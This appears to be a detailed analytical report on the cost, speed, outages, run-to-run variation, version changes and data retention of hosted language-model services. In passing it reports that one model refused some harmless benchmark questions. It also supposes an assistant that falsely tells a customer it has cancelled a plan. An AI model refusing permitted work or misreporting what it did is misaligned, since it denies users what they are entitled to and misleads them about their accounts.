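Caching saves little time in most chats. At the rates Epoch AI measured, skipping 10,000 tokens of a prompt would save between 0.1 and 0.2 seconds. The saving in money is much larger. OpenAI's *Flagship models* price list shows that GPT-6.2 Astra costs $8 per million input tokens, or $0.40 per million if they are cached. Storing the text costs $10 per million tokens for 30 minutes or $20 for 12 hours. The 30-minute option pays for itself the first time another request uses the cached text, and the 12-hour option does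 so the second time.

Streaming costs nothing extra. People read about 240 words a minute, or about five tokens per second, so an answer streamed at 60 tokens per second appears much faster than they can read it. Faster output helps mostly when the reader skims, or when software needs the complete answer before it can act. But a company that streams can't check the whole answer before showing it, and a security filter that must read the full text first removes the benefit of streaming.

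### Paying for speed

Anthropic sells a fast mode similar to OpenAI's, and describes it as the same model in "a faster inference configuration", with no change in capability. Anthropic doesn't say how it gets the speed, though running smaller batches would have this effect. OpenAI launched its fastest tier, Ultrafast, on chips from Cerebras, a company that specialises in fast AI hardware. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) advertised up to 750 tokens per second for GPT-5.6 Sol, or up to 14 times the standard speed.

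The terms below applied in early December 2026. Prices are per million input and output tokens.

| | Anthropic fast mode | OpenAI Fast mode | OpenAI Ultrafast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertised speed | Up to 2.5 times standard | Up to 2.5 times standard | Up to 14 times standard, for GPT-5.6 Sol in the August preview |
| Price | Claude Opus 5.5: $8 / $40; Claude Opus 5: $10 / $50, twice standard | GPT-6.2 Astra: $16 / $80, twice standard | GPT-6.2 Astra: $24 / $120, three times standard; six times from March 2027 |
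| Speed guarantee | None listed | For GPT-5.6 and earlier, under eligible Enterprise agreements; none for GPT-6 Astra | None listed |
| Not available for | Batch jobs, Priority Tier commitments, most Claude models | Fine-tuned models, embeddings | Organisations to which OpenAI has not given access |

The "up to 2.5 times" figure for Fast mode is a maximum. Vercel, a hosting company that passes requests on to many providers, reports a median of 84 tokens per second for GPT-6 Astra in Fast mode on its customers' traffic. That is about 1.8 times the standard speed that Artificial Analysis measured. The ratio is rough because the two companies measure different requests in different ways, but it doesn't support planning on the full 2.5 times.

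Where OpenAI guarantees speed, the minimum is 50 tokens per second for GPT-5.5, 70 for GPT-5.6 Terra and 100 for GPT-5.6 Luna, each for 99% of the measured service. OpenAI lists no matching limit on time to first token. Anthropic says its fast mode speeds up the writing but doesn't shorten the wait for the first token, which makes it poor value for short replies.

Fast mode for Claude Opus 5 is much worse value for short replies than for long ones. With a 5,000-token prompt and the speeds from the earlier example, it adds 7.5 cents to a 2,000-token answer and saves 20 seconds, or $13.50 per hour of waiting avoided. That is cheap if an engineer is sitting idle. For a 40-token reply, it adds 2.6 cents and saves 0.4 seconds, or $234 per hour. The provider also doubles the price of the input tokens, although the model reads them no sooner.

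The two companies also handle shortages differently. When a deployer exceeds its fast-mode limit or capacity runs out, Anthropic returns an error, and the deployer's software must either wait or resend the request at standard speed. Anthropic's client library waits and retries twice by default, which can reduce the time saved. OpenAI may move the request to its standard tier. To avoid this, it advises customers who have reached a million input tokens per minute to increase traffic by no more than 50% every 15 minutes. At that pace, a tenfold increase takes about an hour and a half, so a company that expects a rush of requests after announcing a price rise would have to start switching to Fast mode before the morning of the announcement.

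A fast tier may also be unavailable where the deployer buys the model. AWS's *GPT-6 Astra* lists only the standard tier for that model on Amazon Bedrock. OpenAI's documentation excludes GPT-6 Sol from Fast mode with regional data settings in Europe, but its FAQ, updated in early December, includes it.

Faster service has become much cheaper this year. When Anthropic launched fast mode in February 2026, Willison (2026) noted that long prompts on Claude Opus 4.6 would cost $60 per million input tokens and $225 per million output tokens. That was six times the ordinary prices of $10 and $37.50, whereas fast mode on Claude Opus 5 now costs twice the ordinary price. Ultrafast is set to become more expensive in March, when its introductory price of three times the ordinary rate rises to six times. Products that depend on the introductory price will need a cheaper plan by then.

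Some users paid even the old multiple. SemiAnalysis, a chip and AI research firm, found that its engineers were reluctant to adopt Claude Opus 4.7 because it had no fast mode yet. Many would give up a little quality for 2.5 times the speed at six times the price, and said the speed let them reach a "flow state". This is an anecdote from one firm of heavy users with expensive time, so a retailer can't use it to estimate how many shoppers leave after three seconds. OpenAI suggests that faster answers could prevent abandoned shopping carts, but its announcement gives no measurements. The subscription company would learn more by delaying a random share of its chats by a second or two and counting how many customers leave.

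### Phone calls and overnight jobs

Voice assistants have the strictest time limits. In ordinary conversation, people usually reply within a few tenths of a second. A caller who hears nothing for several seconds may start talking again, or assume the line has dropped and hang up. The model gets only part of that time because, in the usual design, software must first detect that the caller has finished and turn the speech into text, and then turn the model's answer back into speech. Some newer models process audio directly, which removes some of these steps.

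Once a voice assistant starts talking, output speed hardly matters. Speech at 150 words a minute uses about 3.3 tokens per second, so a model that writes 60 tokens per second is 18 times faster than it needs to be. The delay that matters comes before the first words and includes hidden reasoning and tool calls. A thousand reasoning tokens take 17 seconds at 60 tokens per second, which is longer than callers are likely to wait, but 1.3 seconds at Ultrafast's advertised 750. This is why a very fast tier could be worth its price for voice, and why teams building voice agents named delay as their top challenge in the Berkeley interviews.

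The cheaper way to reduce the delay is to use a small model. Artificial Analysis measured 0.19 seconds to the first answer token for Tiny Aya Global and 0.44 seconds for Phi-4 Multimodal, though both are far less capable than the leading models. A deployer can have a small model keep the conversation going and tell the caller that it is checking the account while a larger model works on the difficult part. The caller waits just as long for the result but knows that the assistant is still there.

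Work that can wait overnight costs less, because a provider can run it when its chips would otherwise be idle. If the company used GPT-6.2 Sol to summarise 100,000 old enquiries, at 2,000 input tokens and 300 output tokens each, it would pay $700 at OpenAI's standard rates. OpenAI takes 30% off for background requests with a two-hour completion window and 40% off for an eight-hour one, reducing the bill to $490 or $420. Its Batch service, for jobs submitted in bulk, halves the price to $350. The same summaries would cost $1,400 in Fast mode and $4,200 at Ultrafast's price from March, with no benefit if nobody reads them until morning.

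## Outages, capacity limits and backup providers

In busy hours, chips can run short, and a rush of requests can make a service fail as well as slow down. Chu, Talluri and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Characterization of Outages and Incidents in Public Services*, studied the incidents that OpenAI, Anthropic and Character.AI had reported by August 2024. Failures peaked between 8:00 and 16:00 Pacific time, and at OpenAI and Anthropic they came mostly on weekdays. Those hours are 17:00 to 1:00 in Central Europe, so the subscription company should expect many of its failures in the evening, when customers are at home and have time to sort out their bills.

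### Why hosted models fail so often

For Nordic APIs' *API Reliability Report 2026* (2026), a monitoring company collected the incidents that more than 215 online services published between October 2025 and February 2026. The 19 AI services averaged more incidents each than any other category. Cloud companies reported fewer incidents, though one fault could spread much further, and the payment company Stripe reported almost none. Each company decides what to publish, so those that disclose fewer of their incidents appear more reliable than they are.

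One reason is that a language model occupies expensive chips for seconds or minutes per request, while an ordinary web service needs a cheap processor for milliseconds. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025) analysed 156 serious incidents at Microsoft from April to June 2025. In 60% of them, the fault lay in the inference engine, the software that runs the model on the chips. Requests that timed out made up 40% of those faults and machines that ran out of resources another 29%, together about two in five of all the incidents. When a machine broke, engineers could move its work elsewhere only if they had spare chips. Three quarters of the incidents involved models that don't reason. Reasoning models occupy the chips for longer, so the shares may be different today.

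New models add to the strain because a launch draws extra traffic to software that has just changed. On 10 November 2026, Anthropic recorded four minutes of overload errors on two new models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. *AIDA* (Wu, 2026) compiles a registry of AI outages from January 2025 to October 2026. Among the disruptions with a stated cause, 27% began at a cloud company that the provider relied on, 20% followed a new deployment or changed setting, and 19% came from overload. But 95% of the status reports give no cause, so these shares cover only the few incidents that providers explained. Anthropic's *Elevated error rates across multiple models* (2026), for example, contains three notes saying that the company was investigating and a fourth, posted 31 minutes after the first, saying that the incident was over.

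Providers ration capacity with rate limits, which usually cap the requests and tokens a customer can send per minute. Suppose the subscription company announces a price rise and gets 20 enquiries a minute, each needing five model calls with 3,000 input tokens. It needs 300,000 tokens a minute, but its limit is 200,000. If the provider refuses calls at random and the software abandons an enquiry after one refusal, only about half the enquiries finish, because the abandoned ones use part of the limit. The company does better if it admits 13 enquiries a minute, which fit within the limit, and asks the other customers to wait.

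Providers can also enforce limits by mistake. Pingoru's *Anthropic Outage History* (2026), which collects Anthropic's status reports, includes an incident on 7 October 2026 in which Anthropic wrongly paused some organisations for reaching their spending limit. Their requests failed although the models were working.

### Why the uptime figures disagree

Published availability figures for the same companies range from nearly perfect to alarmingly low. Chu and colleagues calculated theirs from status pages. Uptime Institute's *As AI models improve, availability lags behind* (2026) cites a figure Anthropic reported and calls it substandard for enterprise use. Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI (2026) publish their own running totals. Nordic APIs based its estimate on incident logs, and Pulsetic's *OpenAI vs. ChatGPT* uses data from an outside monitoring service.

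| Service and period | Source | Uptime | Hours lost per 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API, February 2021 to August 2024 | Chu and colleagues | 99.82% | 3.9 |
| Anthropic API, July 2023 to August 2024 | Chu and colleagues | 99.92% | 1.7 |
| OpenAI overall, October 2025 to February 2026 | Nordic APIs | about 99.76% | 5.2 |
| OpenAI APIs, December 2025 to March 2026 | OpenAI | 99.99% | 0.2 |
| Claude API, 90 days to late April 2026 | Uptime Institute | 99.05% | 20.5 |
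| Claude API, 90 days to 10 June 2026 | Anthropic | 99.17% | 17.9 |
| Claude API, 90 days to 26 August 2026 | Anthropic | 99.46% | 11.7 |
| OpenAI, 90 days to about June 2026 | Pulsetic | 87.26% | 275 |

Much of the disagreement comes from partial outages, in which only some requests fail. OpenAI counts a minute of partial outage as 0.3 minutes of downtime, and Chu and colleagues applied the same weight to every provider. All of the Anthropic API's outages in their data were partial, so counting them in full would more than triple its downtime and lower its uptime from 99.92% to 99.72%.

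OpenAI's 99.99% API uptime figure is also an average across all tiers, models and types of error. It allows only 13 minutes of downtime in 90 days, yet Nordic APIs counted 11 OpenAI incidents in 28 days of January 2026, most of which took 30 to 90 minutes to resolve. The two are consistent if some incidents didn't affect the API and the others affected only a small share of its requests, but customers using a model that failed would have had more downtime than the average implies.

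Some trackers count every hour with an open incident, however minor. Pingoru counted 371 such hours for Anthropic out of June's 720, and its *OpenAI API Outage History* (2026) lists 392 for OpenAI's API. Anthropic's own figure implies about 12 hours lost over the 90 days to late August, which include all of June. One incident in October lasted more than six days but affected only the usage reports on Anthropic's developer site.

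Wu counts 303 disruptions of one to 24 hours that matter to developers at Anthropic, totalling 838 hours, and 175 at OpenAI, totalling 887. Anthropic's were more frequent and shorter, and Chu and colleagues found the same pattern for the two companies' main services in 2024. According to ICT Business' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows*, the network-testing company Ookla counted days on which complaints about an app exceeded ten times their usual level. It found six such days across four AI apps in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 a year later, 39 of them for Claude. But Claude drew almost no complaints in early 2025, so its growing user base alone would have made the threshold easier to reach.

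By Anthropic's own measure, its uptime improved between April and August 2026. Comparing it with OpenAI's is much harder, so a company choosing between them should send a small, steady stream of its own requests to both and count the failures.

### What credits and reserved capacity cover

A contract can make a provider pay for downtime, but not much. Suppose the company sends 100,000 enquiries a month to model A, at 5 cents each, and A's service is up 99.05% of the time. About 950 enquiries fail, and staff handle them at $6 each, which costs $5,700. A 10% credit, the smallest that AWS and Google Cloud offer, returns $500 of the $5,000 AI bill. A promise of 99.9% uptime, such as OpenAI's for Fast mode, allows about two hours of downtime in 90 days. AWS and Google Cloud give no credit when a customer outgrows its rate limit.

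Reserved capacity protects a customer from other customers' surges, but not from software bugs or failed login systems. If Wu's shares are representative, it would address about a fifth of disruptions. The Microsoft incidents suggest a larger share, but some of their timeouts came from long requests and would have happened on reserved chips too. OpenAI says availability may differ between pay-as-you-go and reserved-capacity customers, but it publishes one figure for all of them, so a buyer can't tell how much difference a reservation makes.

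The customer also pays for reserved chips while they sit idle. The company's 100,000 monthly enquiries average 2.3 a minute, so if it reserved enough capacity for a rush of 20 a minute, it would use about 12% of what it paid for. It would cost far less to reserve enough for an ordinary evening and make people wait during the rare rush.

### How much a second provider helps

A deployer can also send requests elsewhere when its first provider fails. If two providers fail independently, the time both are down is the length of the period multiplied by each one's share of downtime. For two services at 99.05% over 90 days, or 2,160 hours, that is

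2,160 × 0.0095 × 0.0095 ≈ 0.195 hours,

or about 12 minutes, compared with 20.5 hours for one provider alone.

The result depends heavily on the providers' outages being independent. If a tenth of each provider's downtime has a common cause that hits both at once, they share 2.05 hours of outage. The remaining downtime overlaps by chance for another 9 or 10 minutes, for a total of about 2.2 hours. Even if only 1% is shared, the joint downtime is 24 minutes, double what it would be if the outages were fully independent. Adding a third provider would cut the chance overlap to seconds but would not prevent shared outages if the same fault hit all three.

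Two providers can also fail at the same time without a shared fault, because both are busy at the same time of day. If all their downtime fell within the same eight hours each day, the expected overlap would triple to 35 minutes.

Chu and colleagues found no correlation between failures at different providers and concluded that one could back up another, but they had too little data to establish independence. On the 25 days when Anthropic's API had outages, OpenAI's API failed once and ChatGPT five times. ChatGPT had outages on about 11% of all days, so chance alone would produce about three. Providers have also come to share more suppliers since the study. A fault at the network company Cloudflare on 18 November 2025 took down parts of OpenAI's service along with thousands of websites. ITPro's *AI is increasingly becoming operational infrastructure rather than a productivity add-on* reports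 that Anthropic rents all the computing capacity of Colossus 1, a data centre owned by SpaceX, whose AI business runs the rival model Grok.

### The morning of 3 September 2026

That arrangement may have mattered on 3 September 2026, when Claude, Grok and ChatGPT all failed within a few hours. Walker (2026), in *Widespread AI outage underway*, called it unusual for all three to go down at once. CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* reports that Claude's errors began at about 13:23 UTC and Grok's at 13:30. According to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026), Claude recovered by 16:16. Grok's outage lasted three hours and 37 minutes, until 17:07. OpenAI blamed a routing error for the outage that kept some users out of ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, from 14:43 to 15:17.

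Ticong (2026), in *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*, calculates that all three had problems at the same time for 93 minutes. That is exactly the time from OpenAI's first errors to Claude's recovery, so Ticong seems to count ChatGPT as down throughout. OpenAI's account implies an overlap of 34 minutes, plus part of a second period of errors that OpenAI recorded later.

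The choice of backup made a large difference that day. A deployer that used Claude with Grok as its backup had trouble with both APIs for two hours and 46 minutes, which is longer than the 90-day total calculated by assuming that a tenth of downtime is shared. A deployer that used Claude with OpenAI's API may have had no joint outage, because OpenAI named only ChatGPT and Codex as affected. Some requests to each service still succeeded, so these times overstate the loss.

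SpaceX's AI business blamed an outage at its Memphis computing centre and apologised to its "impacted compute partners". Anthropic cited an infrastructure issue without naming a supplier. It is therefore plausible that the Claude and Grok outages had a common cause, but no company has confirmed this. ITPro also mentions speculation that users switching from Claude and Grok overloaded OpenAI. OpenAI's explanation doesn't support this, although a popular backup could be overloaded that way. Tech Newsday's *AI meltdown* (2024) reported that when ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity went down together in June 2024, Perplexity's problem was a surge in requests.

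By Wu's broad count, Anthropic and OpenAI each had disruptions during about 5% of all hours. Even if their failures were independent, two providers with that record would have disruptions at the same time for about six hours in every 90 days, so one morning of overlapping disruptions doesn't disprove independence. Part of each service would still work during most of those hours. A careful company would plan for a few hours of simultaneous disruption each quarter instead of 12 minutes.

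### Switching to the backup, step by step

First, the company's software has to detect the failure itself, because status pages are too slow. In the August 2026 incidents for which Anthropic gave a start time, it posted the first public notice between nine minutes and almost four hours after the errors began. On 14 August, an invalid certificate also kept users out of the status page.

The software therefore needs a timeout, a limit on how long it waits. Nordic APIs suggests five seconds for calls that don't stream, but that would cut off many good answers from a reasoning model, which may work for 20 seconds before it writes anything. For streamed answers, the company can set one limit on the wait for the first token and another on the gap between tokens. The first limit can be a little above the 99th percentile of the waits it has measured. At Microsoft, some requests timed out at the front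 end even though the server later finished them. After engineers began streaming long answers and made related changes, one customer's rate of such timeouts fell from 2.72% to 0.47%.

The software should then retry, but only after errors that may pass, such as an overload, because a malformed request will fail every time. It should wait longer after each attempt and add a random delay, so that thousands of clients don't return in the same second. Without these precautions, retries can prolong the outage, a problem engineers call a retry storm. If half of all attempts fail and each request gets up to three attempts, an overloaded service receives 75% more traffic. If the app, the company's gateway and the provider's client library each make three attempts, one customer's click can become 27 requests, so only one of these layers should retry.

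Retrying an action can repeat it. For example, a cancellation that timed out may still have gone through, so each cancellation should carry a unique number that lets the billing system ignore duplicates.

If failures continue, a circuit breaker stops sending requests to the failing provider for a while, then tests it with a few. Nordic APIs gives the example of a breaker that trips after five failures in a row and waits 30 seconds. That works for a total outage, but most AI outages are partial. If 20% of requests fail at random, this breaker would take about 3,900 requests on average to trip, and about 780 of those would have failed. A breaker that trips when more than, say, 10% of the last 200 requests have failed would react much sooner.

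The request then goes to the backup, which needs its own tested prompt. A different model may respond differently to the same instructions or require another format for tool calls. A team can instead buy the same model from a second provider, such as Claude through Amazon Bedrock, which draws on separate capacity and needs fewer changes. This gives no protection if the model itself becomes unavailable, as two of Anthropic's models did in June 2026.

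Ticong advises teams to test the plan by removing the main model from a workflow and checking that people can finish the same task without new access or rebuilt prompts. The company could also route 5% of its ordinary traffic to the backup every day, which would reveal an expired key or a low rate limit before an emergency. An untested switch can waste most of the benefit of having a backup. If the switch fails for a tenth of the first provider's downtime, the company loses about two hours of service in 90 days, however reliable the backup is.

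### What a backup can make worse

A weaker backup is usually better than none. Suppose model A resolves 94% of enquiries and its backup, model B, resolves 90%. Over 90 days, A's downtime affects about 2,850 of 300,000 enquiries. B would fail to resolve about 285 of these, 114 more than A would have, but without a backup all 2,850 would fail. B could still do more harm than an outage if it makes serious mistakes, such as cancelling the wrong account. In that case the company could let B answer questions but leave cancellations to staff.

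Switching to a backup provider can weaken privacy. A company may have zero data retention and European processing with its first provider, while the backup's standard terms allow it to keep prompts for 30 days and run the model in the United States. When the software switches, it automatically sends the backup the whole conversation and the customer's account record, and nobody may notice until an audit. Moving a request to another region of the same provider can also break a promise of regional processing. The software therefore needs a list of backups that the company has approved for each kind of data, and it should refuse to send the request anywhere else, even during an outage.

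The last fallback should not depend on an AI provider. Stored answers can deal with common questions, and an ordinary web form can let customers cancel a plan. Wu cites research by Brynjolfsson and colleagues which found that customer-support staff who had worked with an AI assistant for several months kept their faster pace when it went down. A company that still has such staff, rather than having replaced them, can therefore hand them the difficult cases during an outage.

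## Behaviour that varies between runs and model versions

A provider that answers every request on time can still give different answers to the same request on different days. Part of this variation comes from how models generate text. The rest comes from changes to the service, some of which the provider makes without telling customers.

### Why the same prompt gives different answers

Software picks each token partly at random from the probabilities the model has calculated, and a setting called temperature controls how random the pick is. At temperature 0 the software always takes the likeliest token, but on most services the same prompt can still produce different answers. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces this to how many requests the server is handling together, which affects the order in which it adds numbers. Computers round as they add, so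 a different order can change the last digits of the result. When two tokens are almost equally likely, that small change can determine which one is picked, and the model then continues from a different word.

In a test by the lab that *The Unseen Variable* describes, an open-weight model produced 80 different answers to one prompt in 1,000 runs at temperature 0. With software that always adds numbers in the same order, all 1,000 answers were identical. But LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34% for its version of such software and 61.5% for the lab's. In an experiment in *LLM-42* (2026), a server handling 11 requests dropped from 931 to 415 tokens per second when one of them needed repeatable output. Repeatable output can also still be wrong, such as when a system gives the same incorrect notice period every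 time.

An agent's behaviour can vary in more ways. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) describes a support agent that receives the same message in three runs. It asks a clarifying question in one, checks the account in another and recommends handing the case to a person in the third. A search tool may also return a different document, or the account record may have changed since the last run. To replay a failure, the company therefore has to save the full prompt, every tool result, and the model version and settings.

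### Counting repeated successes

The pass^k measure is the chance that a model succeeds in all k attempts at the same task, averaged over the tasks. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) notes that if the attempts are independent, a task's pass^k is its single-try success rate raised to the power k. Models that all average 90% on single tries can therefore have very different pass^k scores, depending on how their success rates vary between tasks.

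| How the successes are spread | One try | All 4 tries | All 8 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task succeeds 90% of the time | 90% | 66% | 43% |
| Half the tasks always succeed, half succeed 80% of the time | 90% | 70% | 58% |
| Nine tasks in ten always succeed, the tenth never does | 90% | 90% | 90% |

The 43% is the chance that the first assistant gives all eight customers a good result when they send the same enquiry. Each customer still has a 90% chance of a good result. If the eight enquiries are different and picked at random, the chance that all eight get a good result is about 43% with any of the three assistants.

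A single run per task can't tell these assistants apart, yet *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) notes that studies of agents too often rely on one. If c of n runs succeed, the usual estimate is

pass^k ≈ C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. With five successes in six runs, 5 of the 15 possible sets of four contain no failure, so the estimate of pass^4 is one third.

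The similarly named pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. It suits work such as programming, where software can test several answers and keep one that works, but not customer chat, where the customer gets only one answer.

### What repeated tests have found

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) applied the stricter measure to questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The test has 544 questions in 136 groups of four, and the questions in a group differ only in details such as names or layout. The Google researchers gave each question to 18 models six times. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. But the estimated chance of getting all four questions in a group right four times each, 16 correct answers in all, averaged only 86%.

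GPT-6.2 Astra did best, getting all 16 answers right in 92% of the groups. It failed on the same few questions nearly every time, and a deployer can find such errors by testing. With random errors and the same 97.8% accuracy on single tries, it would have got all 16 right in only about 70% of the groups (0.978¹⁶). Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind on single tries but 29.4 points behind on groups, partly because it refused some harmless questions. Averaged over all the models, about half the shortfall came from questions a model always got wrong and half from questions it got wrong only sometimes.

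Testing a model on one wording of a question reveals little about how it will handle other wordings. For each of the 12 best models, in 61% to 85% of the four-question groups where it failed at all, it had trouble with only one question and answered the other three correctly every time. A backup model may fail on the same question, as 15 of the 18 models did in one group. More reasoning made answers to text puzzles much more consistent but helped little with images. Raising the effort setting from low to high increased Gemini 4 Carbon's group score from 55% to 98% on mathematical and symbolic tasks, but only from 67% to 70% on visual ones.

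A billing assistant should do better than these figures suggest, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that some model had already got wrong, and 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading images. People without calculators or other tools got 91% right on a single try of the original question in each group. The researchers didn't test how consistent people are, so there is no human figure to compare with the 86%.

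Rabanser and colleagues tested work closer to the subscription company's. They ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each task in two sets, one simulating an airline's customer service and the other consisting of open-ended research. Reliability improved much less than accuracy over that period, rising moderately in customer service and hardly at all in research. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models can do a job in more ways. Most models handled failing tools well, but many still had trouble with reworded instructions. In customer service, the most common breach of the rules was a wrong charge or refund. The customer-service set has only 26 tasks, and the newest models tested, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, now have successors.

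### When the service changes but the name doesn't

A deployer can get different answers without changing anything, because the provider may point a model's name at a newer version, change a default setting, or move the model to other chips or software. For example, before Kelly and colleagues began their final tests, Google had retired Gemini 3.5 Flash and was sending requests for it to Gemini 3.6 Flash, so the researchers left the older model out. A company that missed the announcement could have kept using the old name while a different model answered its customers.

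In August and September 2025, three errors in Anthropic's infrastructure made some of Claude's answers worse. According to *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), the first began on 5 August and sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers meant for much longer prompts. It affected 0.8% of requests until 29 August, when a routine load-balancing change increased the share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so an affected user could get several poor answers in a row.

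The other two faults began on 25 and 26 August. A wrong setting on servers with Google's TPU chips occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. A compiler bug on the same type of chip sometimes made the software drop the most likely next token. Anthropic began reversing the changes on 2 September and finished on 18 September. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) shows that the company opened a public incident in early September, about a month after the first fault began. None of this was downtime under AWS's and Google Cloud's uptime definitions, because the servers returned answers.

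Anthropic's tests missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic's explanation that privacy controls also kept engineers from reading conversations users had not reported. How often customers encountered the first fault depended heavily on where they bought the model. On Amazon Bedrock, it never affected more than 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests, about a ninetieth of the peak on Anthropic's own service.

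In spring 2026 the quality of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, fell because of three deliberate changes. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains that on 4 March the company lowered the default reasoning effort to shorten waits, then restored the old default on 7 April after complaints. On 26 March it released a change that was meant to delete old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for an hour. A bug deleted it again at every later turn, so the tool no longer had a record of why it was doing things, until Anthropic fixed this on 10 April. On 16 April Anthropic added an instruction to keep most final answers to 100 words. Several weeks of tests had shown no harm, but a broader set then found a 3% drop in one test, and Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April. Customers who called the models through the API and wrote their own instructions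 were unaffected.

Users noticed the change in behaviour before Anthropic's tests detected it. InfoQ (2026) reports that many Anthropic staff were using different builds from the public one. It also reports that Stella Laurenzo had audited 6,852 session files and found that the tool was editing code sooner and researching it less. Some users told Fortune (2026) or wrote online that they had cancelled their subscriptions.

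OpenAI had investigated similar complaints about Codex in October 2025. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that the team found several small causes rather than one large one. Some older hardware gave slightly worse results, repeated summarising degraded long conversations, and a bug made the model switch languages mid-sentence in fewer than 0.25% of sessions. The team may not have found every cause. In *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, johnzfitch, an outside developer, traces another fault to a release of 1 October. The developer reported it to OpenAI in January 2026.

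A company can watch for such changes by running a few hundred fixed test cases against the live service every day. This could reveal a large drop in quality after a default setting changes, but it would have missed the early weeks of Anthropic's routing fault. Only 0.8% of requests were going to the wrong servers then, so the fault would have affected two or three of 300 test requests, and some of those would still have produced good answers.

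### Snapshots, retirement and the cost of moving

Requesting a dated snapshot lets the deployer decide when the model itself changes, because the provider promises not to point that name to a newer version. Doing so would not have prevented Anthropic's 2025 faults, which were in the software around the model. Providers also retire snapshots. They announce the date and usually recommend a replacement, and after that date requests either fail or go to another model. A company that runs an open-weight model on its own machines can keep it for as long as it likes.

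By then, much of the product depends on the old version. The team has added instructions to correct its habits, and other software may rely on its answers being in a particular format. Anthropic spends time before each release adjusting Claude Code to the new model, and the word limit that caused trouble in April was meant to curb Claude Opus 4.7's long answers. A company that has fine-tuned the old version, by training it further on its own examples, can't transfer that training to the successor. It has to repeat the training, if the provider offers fine-tuning for the new model at all. A test set built from complaints makes the new model look better than it is, because it contains many of the old model's mistakes and few of the new one's.

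A better model can make a product worse. On *Humanity's First Exam*, GPT-6.2 Astra beats GPT-6 Astra by 92% of question groups to 83% at the highest effort setting tested. At low effort, the newer model gets 74% and the older one 81%. That difference could be chance, since each figure has a margin of error of six or seven points, but a plausible reason is that the newer model used an average of 14 reasoning tokens per question at low effort, while the older one used 65. A company that switched models and left the setting at "low" would have been getting much less reasoning.

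A new version can also fail on requests that the old one handled, even if its average improves. Suppose it resolves 95% of the subscription company's enquiries instead of 94%, because it fixes 3% that used to fail and breaks 2% that used to work. On 100,000 enquiries a month, 2,000 customers would have trouble with requests that the old version handled. At $6 per failure, the one-point gain saves $6,000 a month, so a move that costs $20,000 in engineering and expert time would take more than three months to pay for itself. This helps explain why so many companies keep older models that work well enough.

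### Releasing a new version in stages

Before testing anything, the company should write down the worst results it will accept, as *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends. Otherwise a team that has already spent a month on the new model will be tempted to lower its standards.

It then runs regression tests, giving both versions the same cases several times to check that what used to work still does. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) sorts tasks into those an agent always, sometimes or never solves, and compares two set-ups by counting the tasks that enter or leave the "always" group. Suppose that with the new model 15 of 500 enquiries leave that group and 5 join it. If the versions were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about 4% of the time, so someone should read those 15 conversations before going further. The April word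 limit got through because these tests cover only problems that somebody thought to include.

Next, the company can run the new model in the background on copies of live enquiries while customers see only the old model's replies. This tests the new model on questions nobody thought to include in earlier tests and shows its speed and cost under real traffic. The software must record the new model's tool calls without running them, or the model might cancel real plans. Customers can't respond to the new model's replies, so the company learns little about how a long conversation would go. Running both models roughly doubles the model bill, and the company needs the same data terms from the new model's provider as from the old one's.

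After that, the company gives the new version to, say, 5% of customers. It should keep each customer on one version so that nobody changes models mid-conversation. At 100,000 enquiries a month, the new version handles about 167 a day. If it fails on 8% of them and the old version on 6%, the company needs about 1,500 enquiries to the new version, or nine days, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Rare errors take longer to detect. If the new model cancels the wrong account once in 1,000 enquiries, the company needs 3,000 enquiries, or 18 days, for a 95% chance of seeing it happen at least once.

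The threshold for switching back should depend on the type of error. One confirmed cancellation of the wrong account could be enough. A rise in the failure rate needs more evidence, because on the first day the difference between 6% and 8% is about three enquiries. BoundaryML (2025) advises teams to switch back first and investigate afterwards. That works only if the company has kept the prompt and settings it used with the old model, and the provider still offers that model. Switching back also doesn't restore the accounts that the new version has closed.

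Some errors surface too late for any of these steps to catch. If the assistant falsely tells a customer that it has cancelled their plan, the customer may not notice until the next bill arrives, up to a month later. The company can catch many such cases by comparing the assistant's messages with the billing system each morning. To catch the others, it can limit the new version to 5% of customers for a full 30-day billing cycle. With two weeks for tests and prompt repairs and one week of running in the background, 51 days pass before most customers get the new version. If the provider retires the old snapshot 60 days after announcing it, the company then has nine days left to switch back.

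## What the provider keeps: data retention and misuse monitoring

To try a new model on live enquiries, the subscription company has to send it customers' messages, including names, bills and sometimes a medical reason for cancelling. What the provider does with that text depends on the contract, which functions the company uses and, since June 2026, how capable the model is.

### Four questions about the same text

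On a sales page, "privacy" can mean any of four things. One is whether the provider trains models on customers' text. OpenAI and Anthropic both say they don't train on business customers' data without permission. They could still store the text, so a buyer also has to ask how long they keep it. OpenAI keeps monitoring logs for up to 30 days by default, so text such as a complaint can stay on its disks for a month even if it is never used for training.

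Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that, by default, no employee can read the conversations it keeps from its most capable models. But a small group of approved reviewers can open one through a controlled route, for example after an automated system flags it. A log that the reviewers can't alter records each access.

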